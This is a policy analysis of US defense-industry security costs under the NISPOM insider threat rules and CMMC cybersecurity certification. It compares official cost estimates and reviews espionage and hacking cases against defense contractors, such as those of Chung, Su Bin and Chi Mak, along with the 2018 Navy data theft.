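Until 2017 the Defense Security Service estimated each year what cleared companies spent to protect classified information, and ISOO reported the result to the president. ISOO's *Report to the President* put the estimate for fiscal year 2016 at $1.27 billion, 0.32 percent more than the year before. ISOO's *2017 Report to the President* put the next year's estimate at $1.49 billion, an increase of almost 17 percent.

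Insider threat programs might explain that jump, since fiscal 2017 (October 2016 through September 2017) included the deadlines for setting up the programs and training staff. The increase was roughly $215 million, or about $59,000 for each facility the estimate covers.

ISOO gave no reason for the increase, but insider threat programs probably explain only part of it. Their first phase required fairly little of companies, and Change 2 had also brought new rules for classified computer systems. The survey would also have missed some of the programs' costs, because it covered security staff, meaning people whose jobs exist to carry out the government's security requirements. It wouldn't count an engineer's hour in an awareness course or the time a payroll clerk spends passing on a court order.

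The survey had two questions, according to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*. Companies gave the annual cost of their security staff and estimated what share of their total security costs that was. If the missile company answered $600,000 and 75 percent, its total would be $800,000. Companies avoided a long search for non-labor costs, but the total depended on a security officer's guess at the percentage.

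The sample was better than ISOO's description of the respondents as "volunteer companies" suggests. The Defense Security Service surveyed all 513 facilities in the larger categories and a random sample of about a third of the 3,375 in the smallest. Companies could decline, but about 80 percent took part, and roughly 70 percent gave usable answers.

A bigger problem is that the 2017 figure covers only the 3,658 facilities approved to store classified material, out of more than 12,000 cleared facilities, according to the Department of Defense's 2020 NISPOM rule. The department had not collected costs from the rest, though they also have to run insider threat programs. The $1.49 billion is also the top of a range. Officials added a $73 million margin of error to their central estimate of $1.413 billion to get a ceiling they could be 95 percent confident in. If the margin was similar in 2016,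 chance alone probably doesn't explain a rise of $215 million.

A few large sites dominate the total. The largest facilities spent an average of $4.8 million each, while small businesses with classified storage averaged $133,612. Leaving out the largest facilities cuts the average for companies that aren't small businesses in half, from $864,662 to $432,312.

### What agencies spent

The government's own system for handling classified information cost $16.89 billion in fiscal 2016 and $18.39 billion in 2017. These figures cover the whole executive branch, including the intelligence agencies, so they include far more than the cost of overseeing contractors.

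| Category | 2016 ($ million) | 2017 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information systems | 6,360 | 6,590 |
| Security management, oversight and planning | 4,270 | 5,450 |
| Physical security | 2,430 | 2,630 |
| Personnel security | 2,380 | 2,140 |
| Education, training and awareness | 734 | 836 |
| Classification management | 384 | 388 |
| Operations security and countermeasures against bugging | 210 | 238 |
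| Declassification | 109 | 103 |
| Unique items | 20 | 27 |

The cost figures don't list insider threat programs separately. An agency might reasonably have counted its monitoring software under information systems, its awareness courses under training and its central analysis team under management. The 28 percent rise in management costs in 2017 could therefore include new insider threat staff, but it is weak evidence of that. Management costs had also risen 73 percent in 2016, partly because one agency better understood which costs belonged in that category.

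ISOO said that it could not audit or reconstruct what agencies submitted, and that this undermined the whole reporting process. It had also pointed out in 2016 that agencies would need much of this spending even if they had no classified information, because they would still have buildings to guard and networks to defend.

### After 2017

The annual totals then stopped. In September 2018, Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, suspended the collection of agencies' cost estimates for that year in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (Bradley, 2018). He described this as the first step in a multiyear reform. ISOO later ended data collections that he called "outdated and ineffective," then waived the cost form again for fiscal 2020 and postponed a new questionnaire until 2021.

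ISOO also suspended the survey of companies until someone developed a better method and scheduled an interagency teleconference on cost collection for May 2020. Federal regulations still require the Secretary of Defense to collect industry's costs every year and ISOO to report them to the president, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 32. National Defense § 32.2001.90*.

ISOO is collecting some cost data again, but the cost section of its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives no total for either government or industry. Its one detailed example is agencies' reported spending on security clearance investigations, which fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $714 million in 2022 and about $300 million in 2023, then rose to just over $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drops reflected real cuts or different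 accounting.

The old series therefore covers only one full year of contractors' insider threat programs, when companies were still setting them up, so it can't show what an established program costs to run.

### Ten million dollars against four billion

The Department of Defense estimated that its 2020 rule turning the NISPOM into a regulation would cost the public, mainly cleared companies, $10.52 million a year and the government $0.76 million a year, according to GAO's *Department of Defense* (2021). It estimated that the 2024 CMMC rule would cost about $4 billion a year, according to GAO's *Department of Defense* (2024).

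The CMMC figure converts 20 years of costs into an equal annual amount, using a 7 percent discount rate to give later costs less weight. At 3 percent, it would be about $4.23 billion.

The $4.0 billion estimate for CMMC is about 380 times the $10.52 million estimate for the NISPOM rule, but this ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more the government asked of companies on cybersecurity than on insiders. The CMMC figure includes the government's costs, and adding the government's share to the NISPOM figure lowers the ratio to about 355 to 1. Both estimates also leave things out, which is a more serious problem for the comparison.

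The Department of Defense included only what the 2020 rule changed. The table below uses its figures for companies, in millions of dollars.

| Item | First year | Each year from the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming familiar with the rule | 9.89 | 1.98 |
| Reviewing existing contracts | 54.96 | 0 |
| Training staff to report foreign travel | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Reporting trips and attending briefings | 16.81 | 16.81 |
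| Savings from faster access to classified contracts | −11.81 | −11.81 |
| Net cost | 70.84 | 7.47 |

The largest ongoing cost is for travel reports. Officials estimated it using 543,462 contractor employees with Secret clearances, assuming that each takes 0.89 foreign trips per year and spends half an hour reporting each trip. There are also savings from about 20 companies with parents in allied countries, which no longer have to wait at least 60 days for a special approval. Without those savings, the annual cost would be roughly twice as high.

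Insider threat programs don't appear in the table because companies had been required to run them since 2016. The older survey's $1.49 billion includes their cost but doesn't list it separately from guards, safes and everything else. The $10.52 million is therefore almost no use for estimating what it costs to watch for insiders.

The Department of Defense also left the cost of existing duties out of its CMMC estimate. It assumed that companies already met the requirements for Levels 1 and 2, which had applied since 2016 and 2017, so it counted only the cost of assessing compliance and affirming the results. If the machine shop has to buy encryption software to pass, the estimate includes the hours spent showing the software to an assessor but not its price.

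For Level 3, by contrast, officials included the cost of meeting the 24 extra requirements because those were new. The $4.0 billion therefore covers more than inspections, as the department's worked examples for the program's second year show.

| Second year | Companies newly certified | Assessments and affirmations | New security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 certification | 2,599 | $272.5 million | Left out |
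| Level 3 certification | 50 | $0.6 million | $275.2 million |

New security at 50 companies would cost slightly more than certifying 2,599 others. Certification would account for more of the total in later years, because many more companies would need Level 2 assessments and much of the Level 3 work happens only once. Still, the total depends heavily on whether officials include the cost of the security itself.

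The $4.0 billion is also a forecast for a program the department has since suspended. Companies have spent money preparing for CMMC, but the estimate does not measure how much.

### Cost per company

Cost per company allows for the different sizes of the two groups, but it doesn't fix the problem of what the estimates include. The 2020 rule covers about 12,400 cleared entities, so if they shared its cost equally, each would pay:

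$10,520,000 ÷ 12,400 = $848 a year

The department put the number of defense contractors and subcontractors at about 220,000 in the CMMC rule. If the program were fully in force and those companies shared the whole cost, including the government's small part, each would pay:

$3,998,690,967 ÷ 220,000 = $18,176 a year

Using the 337,968 companies from the later contract rule would lower the result to $11,832. I use 220,000 because it comes from the same rule as the cost.

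On these figures, CMMC costs a company about 21 times as much as the 2020 NISPOM rule. But the survey of cleared companies reverses the comparison:

$1,413,150,249 ÷ 3,658 = $386,318 a year

This NISPOM figure is about 21 times the CMMC figure. It covers all security for classified information at facilities that store it, in 2017 dollars. The CMMC figure is in 2023 dollars, covers mostly different companies, and excludes most of their security costs. Either set of rules can look about 21 times as expensive as the other, depending on which official NISPOM figure is used. The matching ratios are a coincidence.

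The CMMC average also conceals enormous differences between companies. These are the department's estimates over a three-year cycle, for one system per company.

| Requirement | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessments | $17,931 | $12,126 |
| Level 2 self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 certification | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 certification | $12,802 | $44,445 |
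| New security for Level 3 | $4.17 million | $33.46 million |

A company seeking Level 3 would also have to pay for Level 2 certification. At Level 1, officials estimated that a small company would pay more than a larger one because they assumed it would hire an outside computer specialist at $260.28 an hour, while the larger company would use its own staff.

### The machine shop's bill

The Department of Defense estimated the initial cost of a Level 2 certification for a small company at $101,752. Regrouping that estimate by who does the work shows where the machine shop's money would go.

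| Who does the work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Outside computer specialists helping the shop prepare and take part | $45,809 |
| The assessment organization | $31,234 |
| The shop's director | $24,005 |
| The shop's own computer staff | $704 |

Two later affirmations, at $1,459 each, bring the three-year total to $104,670. The assessors account for less than a third of the initial cost, assuming a team of three working 40 hours each. The director would spend 126 hours on the certification, or more than three working weeks.

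A self-assessment would cost $37,196 over the same three years, so the suspension saves the shop an estimated $67,474, or about $22,500 a year. The assessors' fee accounts for less than half of the saving, and the rest comes mainly from needing less outside help and less of the director's time.

The actual cost could easily be higher, because the department assumed that companies would pass at the first attempt and left out the cost of fixing any gaps. It also acknowledged that the supply of assessors would affect prices, and since assessors are scarce, its figure of $260.28 an hour may have been too low. A larger company would pay only about 13 percent more than the shop, which lends some support to small firms' complaints about the burden.

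### What oversight costs the government

DCSA spent more than $160 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025 and had over 470 people working on it, according to GAO. The spending comes to about $13,000 for each cleared facility. It covers clearing companies and authorizing computer systems as well as inspections, so the total doesn't show how much DCSA spends on checking insider threat programs.

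DCSA's spending on industrial security rose from $102.8 million in fiscal 2023 to $163 million in fiscal 2025, according to *DCSA Industrial Security Spending Surged to $163 Million in FY2025*, a summary of GAO's figures. Of the 76 positions DCSA added in fiscal 2025, 42 were at headquarters, partly to handle new duties in vetting companies. The increase in spending therefore overstates any increase in inspections.

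DCSA's *Budget Estimates FY 2024* lists "Industrial Security Activities" and "Insider Threat" as separate research and development lines, so comparing them leaves out inspectors' ordinary work and what companies spend on their own programs. HigherGov's *National Industrial Security Systems (NISS)* reports a fiscal 2026 request of $34.7 million for another development line, which funds the data system DCSA uses to oversee cleared companies.

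The government's share of the CMMC estimate covers Level 3 assessments, the program office and a database for assessment results. The database cost about $4.6 million to build, and officials expected it to cost about $2.1 million a year to run. CMMC oversight would cost the government less than DCSA's oversight does, partly because companies would pay for most of the CMMC work.

The CMMC estimate also excludes the cost of the Defense Cyber Crime Center. Because the center does much besides handling mandatory incident reports, a fair total would include only the part of its budget that supports the reporting rules, plus the cost of any free services that companies use to comply with them.

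### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would cover the same companies in the same year and include the full cost of both sets of duties. The cost of an insider threat program includes its staff, monitoring software, training hours and the time other departments spend supplying information. The cost of protecting CUI includes meeting the 110 requirements and reporting incidents, as well as assessment.

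The missing security costs for CUI could be large. At Level 3, the department expected a small company to spend $2.7 million on initial security work and only $9,050 on the initial assessment, a ratio of about 300 to 1. That ratio doesn't apply to Level 2, because the extra requirements at Level 3 are meant to defend against much more capable attackers. But one full-time security employee would probably cost more than the shop's certification, which would be about $35,000 a year.

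Some costs would also need dividing between the two sets of rules. At the missile company, an administrator who reviews logs may be looking for both dishonest employees and hackers, and charging the whole salary to each set would count it twice. Adding companies' costs to the government's can also count money twice, because companies can recover some security costs through their Department of Defense contracts.

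The department could get much of this information by reviving the old survey and adding a few questions. The new version would need to include cleared facilities that don't store classified material and a random sample of companies that have only CUI. About 80 percent of the companies approached answered the old survey, partly because it was so short, so asking for rough totals would be better than demanding a detailed account of every password tool and training session.

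## What is known about losses to insiders and to network intruders

No one has published totals for what American defense companies lose to insiders or to hackers. The evidence consists of several counts of cases, one widely quoted estimate for the whole economy, and records of individual thefts. The theft records are much fuller for insiders, mainly because insiders tend to end up in American courts.

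### Four ways to measure a theft

Counting cases is the easiest method and the crudest, since a case can involve one stolen file or a million. Measuring the volume of data avoids that problem but treats every page as equally important. The one line in the missile company's classified files that gives the radar's range could matter more to an enemy than everything on the machine shop's server.

A third measure is the value of the technology, which people usually equate with its development cost. This probably overstates what the thief saves, because a factory with a stolen drawing of a missile fin still needs the alloy, the machine tools and people who understand why the fin has that shape. It is also a poor estimate of what the United States loses, because it still has the missile.

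Lost military advantage comes closest to the harm that the rules exist to prevent. For example, enemy pilots who know a radar's range can stay outside it. Measuring that loss would require knowing what the rival took, what it would have worked out anyway, and how it used the knowledge. The government addresses such questions in its damage assessments, but it rarely publishes them.

### What the case counts include

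CSIS's survey of Chinese espionage lists 224 publicly reported incidents directed at the United States since 2000. Hacking was involved in 46 percent of them. The other 54 percent includes insider cases along with others, such as a joint venture set up to steal from Lucent and an agent in Taiwan who tried to buy a fighter engine. The survey also covers the whole economy. Only 29 percent of the incidents were attempts to get military technology, and CSIS does not say how many of those involved hacking.

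The entries vary widely in scale. One from January 2013 covers stolen designs for seven weapons systems, including the Aegis and THAAD missile defenses and the Black Hawk helicopter. Another covers a technical director at a paint company who downloaded trade secrets before taking a job in Shanghai. There is also some double counting, since a theft of space shuttle data from NASA networks appears in the same words under April 2005 and April 2006. CSIS calls the list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like." The list leaves out most smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property.

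The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Department of Defense research office, has studied insiders more systematically. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 Americans whose spying or related offenses became known by 2015. It draws on press accounts, books and other open sources, and groups people by when their offenses began.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
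|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
| Held no clearance while spying | 18% | 28% | 43% |

Herbig thinks the rising share of contractors probably reflects the government's heavy hiring of them after September 11, 2001. The rise doesn't show that contractors became less trustworthy. The figures on clearances are more relevant to the division between the two sets of rules. People without clearances often got information through somebody who had one, and others sold what they remembered from an old job. But some passed on only unclassified material, which an insider threat program built around clearance holders could easily miss.

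About three-quarters of the people in the latest group succeeded in passing on information. The study does not put a value on what they passed, and by design it leaves out foreign hackers.

The 14 contractors in the latest group in Herbig's study amount to about one new spy every two years. GAO counted an average of about 240 mandatory cyber incident reports a year. These figures can't show how common hacking is relative to contractor espionage, because many of the reports concerned attacks that may have failed, while most of the people in the study had been caught and convicted.

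The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's (DCSA) own figures cover attempts. Cleared companies report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger's email asking for a missile's specifications, and DCSA analysts decide which ones look like foreign efforts to obtain technology. The agency's *2020 Targeting US Technologies Briefing* (2020) puts 6,121 reports from fiscal 2019 in that category but warns that it is not a full assessment of foreign targeting. In an Air University article, a DCSA official named Redding put the number of suspicious contacts at 30,000 a year, of which 4,000 or 5,000 yield credible reports of enemy activity.

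These totals are a poor measure of losses because an ignored email and a successful theft could each produce one report. They also depend on how alert companies are, so a company that trains its staff well may report more contacts than a careless one that is losing far more. The machine shop has no clearance, so the system doesn't cover it.

The FBI's case figures are similarly limited because they do not separate hackers from insiders or attempts from losses. Christopher Wray, then the bureau's director, said in January 2022 that more than 2,000 investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025). He said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours, or about 730 a year.

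### The estimate of $57 billion to $109 billion

To justify its CMMC rules, the Department of Defense cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The estimate comes from the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which explains the method in an appendix.

They began with stock prices. From news reports they identified 159 cyber incidents between 2014 and January 2017, and found that the victims' shares lost an average of 1.01 percent of their value, relative to the market, in the week after the news. A survey suggested that a company had a 27.7 percent chance of a serious data breach within two years, or 13.85 percent a year. All publicly traded companies together were worth $26.6 trillion, so the annual loss came to:

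13.85% × 1.01% × $26.6 trillion = $37.2 billion

The economists then added losses elsewhere to get the lower estimate.

| Who bears the loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Publicly traded companies | 37.2 |
| Other companies linked to them | 9.2 |
| Closely held companies | 8.7 |
| Government | 0.4 |
| Individuals | 1.5 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 57.1 |

For the upper estimate, they replaced the 13.85 percent with a figure that allowed for incidents companies don't disclose. The news service they used had reported 34 incidents at American companies in 2016. They guessed how many had gone unreported by looking at an earlier campaign in which hackers broke into Google and 34 other companies. Only one of those 34 disclosed the breach publicly. If companies disclose one incident in 34, the 34 reported incidents imply 1,156 in all, enough to affect 26.78 percent of publicly traded companies.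 That raises the estimated loss to $108.6 billion.

The upper figure therefore depends on how companies behaved in a single campaign. If two of the 34 victims had publicly come forward, the same method would give about $55 billion, which is below the lower estimate. The economists acknowledged wanting more examples.

For defense contractors, a bigger problem than the estimate's imprecision is that it relies on falls in share prices, which show what investors expect the company to lose. If China copies a missile, the country is harmed, but the missile's maker may lose very little, because the Air Force will still buy from it and may even need an improved version sooner. The table lists only $0.4 billion for the government, a figure that comes from applying the loss rate for companies to the government sector, without trying to value stolen weapons data. The Council of Economic Advisers itself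 describes the cost of losing national security information as substantial but hard to quantify.

The estimate also can't separate hackers from insiders, because the economists count company insiders among those who carry out malicious cyber activity. It covers bank fraud, ransomware and stolen customer records, and only five of the 290 incidents in the full sample, which goes back to 2000, fell into the category for espionage and theft of intellectual property. Those five were the most damaging on average, costing the victims 6.32 percent of their market value, but five cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. The estimate is reasonable evidence that hacking costs the economy a lot, but almost no evidence about what defense contractors lose, or how.

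### Boeing's aircraft

Individual cases allow a closer comparison, especially where an insider and a group of hackers targeted the same company. Dongfan Chung was an engineer with a Secret clearance who worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and later Boeing. People in China's aviation industry began sending him lists of what they wanted as early as 1979, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (2010).

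When federal agents searched Chung's house in September 2006, they found more than 300,000 pages of company documents, about 250,000 of them in binders in a storage area under the house. The documents covered the shuttle, the Delta IV rocket, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011). They also included papers on the C-17, a military transport plane. Chung had not worked on the C-17 or the Delta IV, according to the indictment described in Scientific American's *Former Boeing engineer convicted of handing over trade secrets*. Limiting each engineer to the files for their own projects might therefore have stopped some of the collecting.

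How much reached China is less clear. Chung sent material on the B-1 bomber in the 1980s, including two dozen manuals. In 2002 and 2003 he downloaded more than 700 shuttle specifications, indexed them, and used correction fluid to hide names, dates and, in one case, a warning that the contents were proprietary. He then flew to China, but prosecutors had no direct evidence that he delivered any of the specifications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* reports that his lawyer said none of the material in the case was classified and nobody had shown Chung sending anything secret.

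The trial didn't establish what the collection was worth. Prosecutors charged only six documents as trade secrets, and four of those concerned an antenna that NASA decided not to put on the shuttle. A Boeing engineer testified that they would show a competitor how many hours Boeing needed for each task and so help it bid lower. That was enough to convict Chung but is almost no help in judging military harm. The judge said he could not "put a price tag" on national security and sentenced Chung to 188 months in prison.

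Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, never worked for Boeing. He told two hackers in China which companies, people and files to look for, and translated some of what they stole. CSIS lists their targets as the C-17 and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The hackers claimed in a report, which the FBI quoted in its criminal complaint, that they had taken 630,000 files on the C-17, about 65 gigabytes. They may have exaggerated, since they hoped to be paid and praised. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received 46 months in prison, the same sentence as Chenguang Gong, the sensor engineer.

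The hackers put the cost of developing the C-17 at $3.4 billion. The Council of Economic Advisers suggested that if China used stolen F-35 designs, it could have saved a significant part of the $350 billion the United States had spent on the fighter through fiscal 2017. But that sum includes the cost of building the planes, and China would still have to pay to build its own.

The council also noted that China's J-31 fighter resembles the F-35, and people have said the same of China's Y-20 transport and the C-17. Resemblance is weak evidence of how much the stolen files helped, because engineers designing aircraft for the same load and the same kind of runway tend to arrive at similar shapes. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, said more cautiously that such breaches could reduce the cost and time rivals need for their own designs. That is very likely true, but he did not say by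 how much.

### The Navy's submarines

Chi Mak worked for Power Paragon, a naval contractor in California, and collected information on the Navy's current and future warships. In October 2005, agents at Los Angeles airport arrested his brother and sister-in-law as they tried to leave for Hong Kong with a computer disk. The Washington Times (2008) reported that, according to American officials, the disk held restricted data on Quiet Electric Drive, a submarine technology.

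None of the information was classified, so prosecutors charged Chi Mak with export violations and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, The Register (2008) reported. He received 293 months in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Agent Sentenced to Over 24 Years in Prison* (2008). The agents had stopped the disk from leaving the country, but nobody could say what had been sent earlier, and the judge wrote that the full extent of the damage would never be known. The investigation also led the FBI to Chung, whose contact in China had recommended passing information through Chi Mak as "faster and safer".

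In January and February 2018, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into the network of a company that did research for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center. The Washington Post reported in June that they had taken 614 gigabytes of data. If the disk at the airport was an ordinary CD, the stolen files would have filled almost 900 such disks. The files included signals and sensor data, material from the Navy's library on electronic warfare, and details of Sea Dragon, a secretive project involving a new anti-ship missile for submarines. The Pentagon had spent or requested more than $300 million for Sea Dragon since late 2015.

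All of it was on the company's unclassified network. Officials told the newspaper that the files were highly sensitive and might count as classified if combined, which is a weakness in any rule that sorts information one document at a time. The project cost at least $300 million, but that figure doesn't measure what the Navy lost. The loss could be much larger if China learned enough to defend its ships against the missile, or smaller if the Navy changed the design in time.

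| | Chung | Su Bin | Chi Mak | Navy contractor, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Insider | Intrusion | Insider | Intrusion |
| Amount | Over 300,000 pages found at home | 630,000 files on the C-17, by the hackers' count | One disk seized, earlier transfers unknown | 614 gigabytes |
| Published figure for value | None | $3.4 billion to develop the C-17 | None | Over $300 million in project funding |
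| Did it reach China? | Some in the 1980s, unproven later | Yes | Not the seized disk, otherwise unclear | Yes |
| Prison term | 188 months | 46 months | 293 months | None known |

These cases suggest that hackers have an advantage in delivery as well as volume. A hacker in China delivers a file by copying it. Chung and Chi Mak still had to get their material out of the country, which gave investigators more time and more chances to catch them. The prison terms don't show how much damage each person did, because they depended on which laws prosecutors could use and whether the defendant pleaded guilty.

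### Two more recent cases

A foreign government can buy an insider's help for little money. Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex*, sold national defense information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. A jury convicted him in August 2025 of six crimes, including espionage and the illegal export of technical data, and in January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison. The payment doesn't measure what the information was worth to China. Like Jack Teixeira, Wei was a serviceman, so his case doesn't test contractors' programs.

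From March to December 2024, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had access to the network of one state's Army National Guard, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that NBC News reported in July 2025. The hackers took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and personal information about service members. They also collected the unit's data traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories.

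Wei's information was damaging in itself, while the Guard's diagrams and passwords are mainly useful for breaking into other networks. Their harm therefore depends on what the hackers do next and how quickly the Guard changes its passwords. A measure based on the cost of developing a technology would assign the diagrams and passwords almost no value.

### Why insiders leave a fuller record

Prosecutors can try an engineer in California, but they can rarely try a hacker in China. A trial produces witnesses, exhibits and a public judgment. Su Bin was unusual because he lived in a country willing to arrest him. The public knows about the 2018 Navy theft mainly because officials talked to a newspaper, and it might otherwise have remained one of hundreds of confidential incident reports.

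GAO's sample of incident reports showed that many companies don't know what they have lost. An intruder who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the only trace may be in a log that the company didn't keep.

Records of insider cases are incomplete too. Herbig explains that prosecutors sometimes accept a plea to a lesser charge to avoid discussing classified information in open court. Spies may also go undetected for decades. Chung's correspondence began 27 years before the search of his house, and Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife, Gwendolyn, spied for Cuba for about 30 years. Any count of people who started spying recently will therefore remain too low for a long time.

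A court record also gives a selective picture of a theft. Because of the time limit for prosecution, prosecutors could charge Chung only with crimes committed after February 2003, and the trade-secret charges covered only the six documents they could prove were secret and economically valuable. The convictions alone would suggest that he stole only some papers about an antenna and a rocket.

The biggest difference between insiders and network intruders may be what they can reach. A hacker abroad has difficulty getting to radar data on an isolated system, while an engineer with a clearance can open it in the course of ordinary work. Myers often memorized information or took notes and carried them home. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance, gave information about nuclear war plans and missile defenses to a Chinese graduate student he was involved with,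 partly by email and partly in conversation. A measure of losses in gigabytes would put the notes and conversations near zero.

This difference isn't absolute. CSIS lists a 2012 theft of classified F-35 information by hackers, and a 2003 theft by hackers that included nuclear weapons test and design data. Insiders can also take large volumes, as the soldier behind the 2010 leak did, because a small drive can now hold more documents than Chung kept in his crawl space.

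### Which channel does more damage

CSIS calls hacking "China's preferred mode of espionage," while *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study of Chinese economic espionage, describes insiders as "the most damaging vector." Both could be right. A spy agency may prefer hacking because it is cheap and safe, even if a well-placed insider does more harm.

Hackers have probably taken more unclassified technical data from defense contractors than insiders have. The Navy theft and Su Bin's campaign were enormous, and the 2013 entry on CSIS's list suggests that they weren't isolated. Insiders could have taken as much only if many thefts on the scale of Chung's went undiscovered. That is possible, since one employee with a portable drive could copy 614 gigabytes in an afternoon, but nothing in the public record suggests that it happened.

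Insiders are the main known source of losses of classified information from isolated systems. This conclusion is less certain, because the government would have strong reasons to hide a successful intrusion into such a system, but it fits the known cases and how the systems work.

The evidence does not show which channel does more damage overall. Comparing them would require deciding how many unclassified drawings are worth one secret, which depends on what the rival wants. Enough drawings from the machine shop and its competitors could help a rival build a similar missile some years sooner, while knowing the radar's range would let it start avoiding the existing missile at once. A government expecting a war next year would probably prefer the range, and one planning for the 2040s might prefer the drawings.

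The Department of Defense is better placed to compare losses to insiders with losses to network intruders, because it has damage assessments for some thefts of both kinds. It could publish a summary that leaves out the names of companies and weapons but lists, for each theft, how the information was taken, what kind of information it was, and whether the department had to change a design or plan. Even a few dozen entries would be more useful than the $57 billion to $109 billion estimate.

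## Whether spending followed the losses

There are no published totals for losses to insiders and hackers, so people outside the government can't check directly whether its efforts matched the losses. Officials may have divided their effort according to the damage they had measured, the latest scandal, or what their legal powers and budgets allowed. Powers and budgets seem to explain the most, while scandals mainly help explain the timing.

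### What officials had measured

If measured damage had guided the rules, officials should have had an estimate of defense losses before writing them. The interim CMMC rule of 2020 comes closest to providing one. In it, the Department of Defense took the White House economists' estimate of losses across the whole economy in 2016, $57 billion to $109 billion, and multiplied it by ten to get $570 billion to $1.09 trillion over a decade. The multiplication adds no information, and the original estimate was not a measure of defense losses.

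Officials estimated that the rule would cost $6.5 billion a year. In its section on benefits, they gave no dollar figure for defense contractors' losses and didn't mention insiders.

Officials had even less evidence about the harm insiders caused. The Pentagon team that studied insiders in 2000 recommended a database of lessons from past incidents, because without one it was hard to judge the size of the problem. In 2015 GAO reported intelligence leaders' view that leaks had done "grave damage," and wrote that insiders may be able to do far more harm than outsiders, but it gave no numbers. GAO also found that the parts of the Defense Department it examined had not built risk assessments into their insider threat programs. The department had no office dedicated to overseeing those programs, and GAO warned that this could make it harder to recommend resources for them.

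### The scandals before each rule

| Decision | Event before it | Delay | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13587, October 2011 | WikiLeaks disclosures, 2010 | About a year | Sharing classified information while keeping it secure |
| First DFARS clause, November 2013 | Theft of designs for seven weapons systems, on CSIS's list for January 2013 | 10 months | Protecting unclassified technical information |
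| Expanded DFARS clause, August 2015 | No single event | – | Carrying out two laws on reporting intrusions |
| Change 2 to the NISPOM, May 2016 | Navy Yard shooting, September 2013 | 32 months | The 2011 order and the shooting |
| Interim CMMC rule, September 2020 | Theft of undersea warfare data, reported June 2018 | 27 months | Losses to malicious cyber activity |
| Suspension of CMMC Phase II, July 2026 | No single event | – | Costs to companies and the need to expand production |

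There is no sign that officials compared insiders with hackers before making any of these decisions.

Leaks or violence by insiders came before the insider rules, and hacking came before most of the network rules. But leaks and thefts are so common that almost any rule will have followed a relevant one. The length of the delay also depends on which event one counts from. GAO wrote that the shootings at Fort Hood in November 2009 and at the Navy Yard drew national attention to insiders, and Change 2 came six and a half years after Fort Hood.

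Ideas that officials had years before the government acted on them are better evidence for the influence of scandals. The Pentagon's 59 recommendations on insiders date from 2000, but Congress and the president didn't order insider threat programs until after the 2010 leak. Something similar happened with "Deliver Uncompromised," the department's plan to make security as important as cost, schedule and performance when it buys weapons. *Deliver Uncompromised* (Nissen, Gronager et al., 2019) traces the phrase to a 2010 conversation between two officials who worried that the government kept tolerating companies that delivered compromised products.

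The department announced the initiative at a congressional hearing in June 2018, according to Hogan Lovells' *Supply chain* (2018). The press reported the theft of undersea warfare data that same month. PubKGroup cited the theft and the Pentagon's ban on Russian Kaspersky software as signs of the risk the initiative addressed.

Some scandals didn't lead to rules aimed at the same kind of threat. Dongfan Chung filled his house with Boeing documents that his lawyer said weren't classified. The government still doesn't require contractors to run insider threat programs to protect unclassified data.

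### Powers and budgets

Each office used the powers it already had. The government decides who gets a clearance, so the security officials who run that system could add duties for cleared companies, but they had no similar power over workers without clearances. The acquisition office, which writes contract terms, conceived CMMC, according to the Department of Defense's 2024 program rule. Contract terms work much better for setting requirements for a company's network than for investigating an employee's debts.

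Contract terms also move most of the cost off the government's security budget. In 2020 the Department of Defense estimated that its new rule would cost companies about $6.5 billion a year and the government $0.3 million, after savings from avoiding duplicate assessments. Companies can raise their prices to recover some of the cost, so the department may eventually pay part of it, but it doesn't have to ask Congress for $6.5 billion for cybersecurity.

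Spending on industrial security at the agency that inspects cleared companies fell from $109.4 million in fiscal 2021 to $102.8 million in 2023, according to GAO. Over the same period, the agency spent about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people. Officials told GAO that vetting had received priority while industrial security funding stayed relatively flat. The agency's budget partly reflects a 2019 merger that gave it much of the vetting work.

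Neither damage nor scandal readily explains the 2026 suspension of CMMC's second phase. The chief information officer titled her memo "Removing Barriers to Defense Industrial Base Expansion," Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes her complaint about "prohibitive compliance costs," which would have applied whether hacking was rising or falling. The Department of War still describes attacks on the industry as "increasingly frequent and complex" on the web page that announces the suspension.

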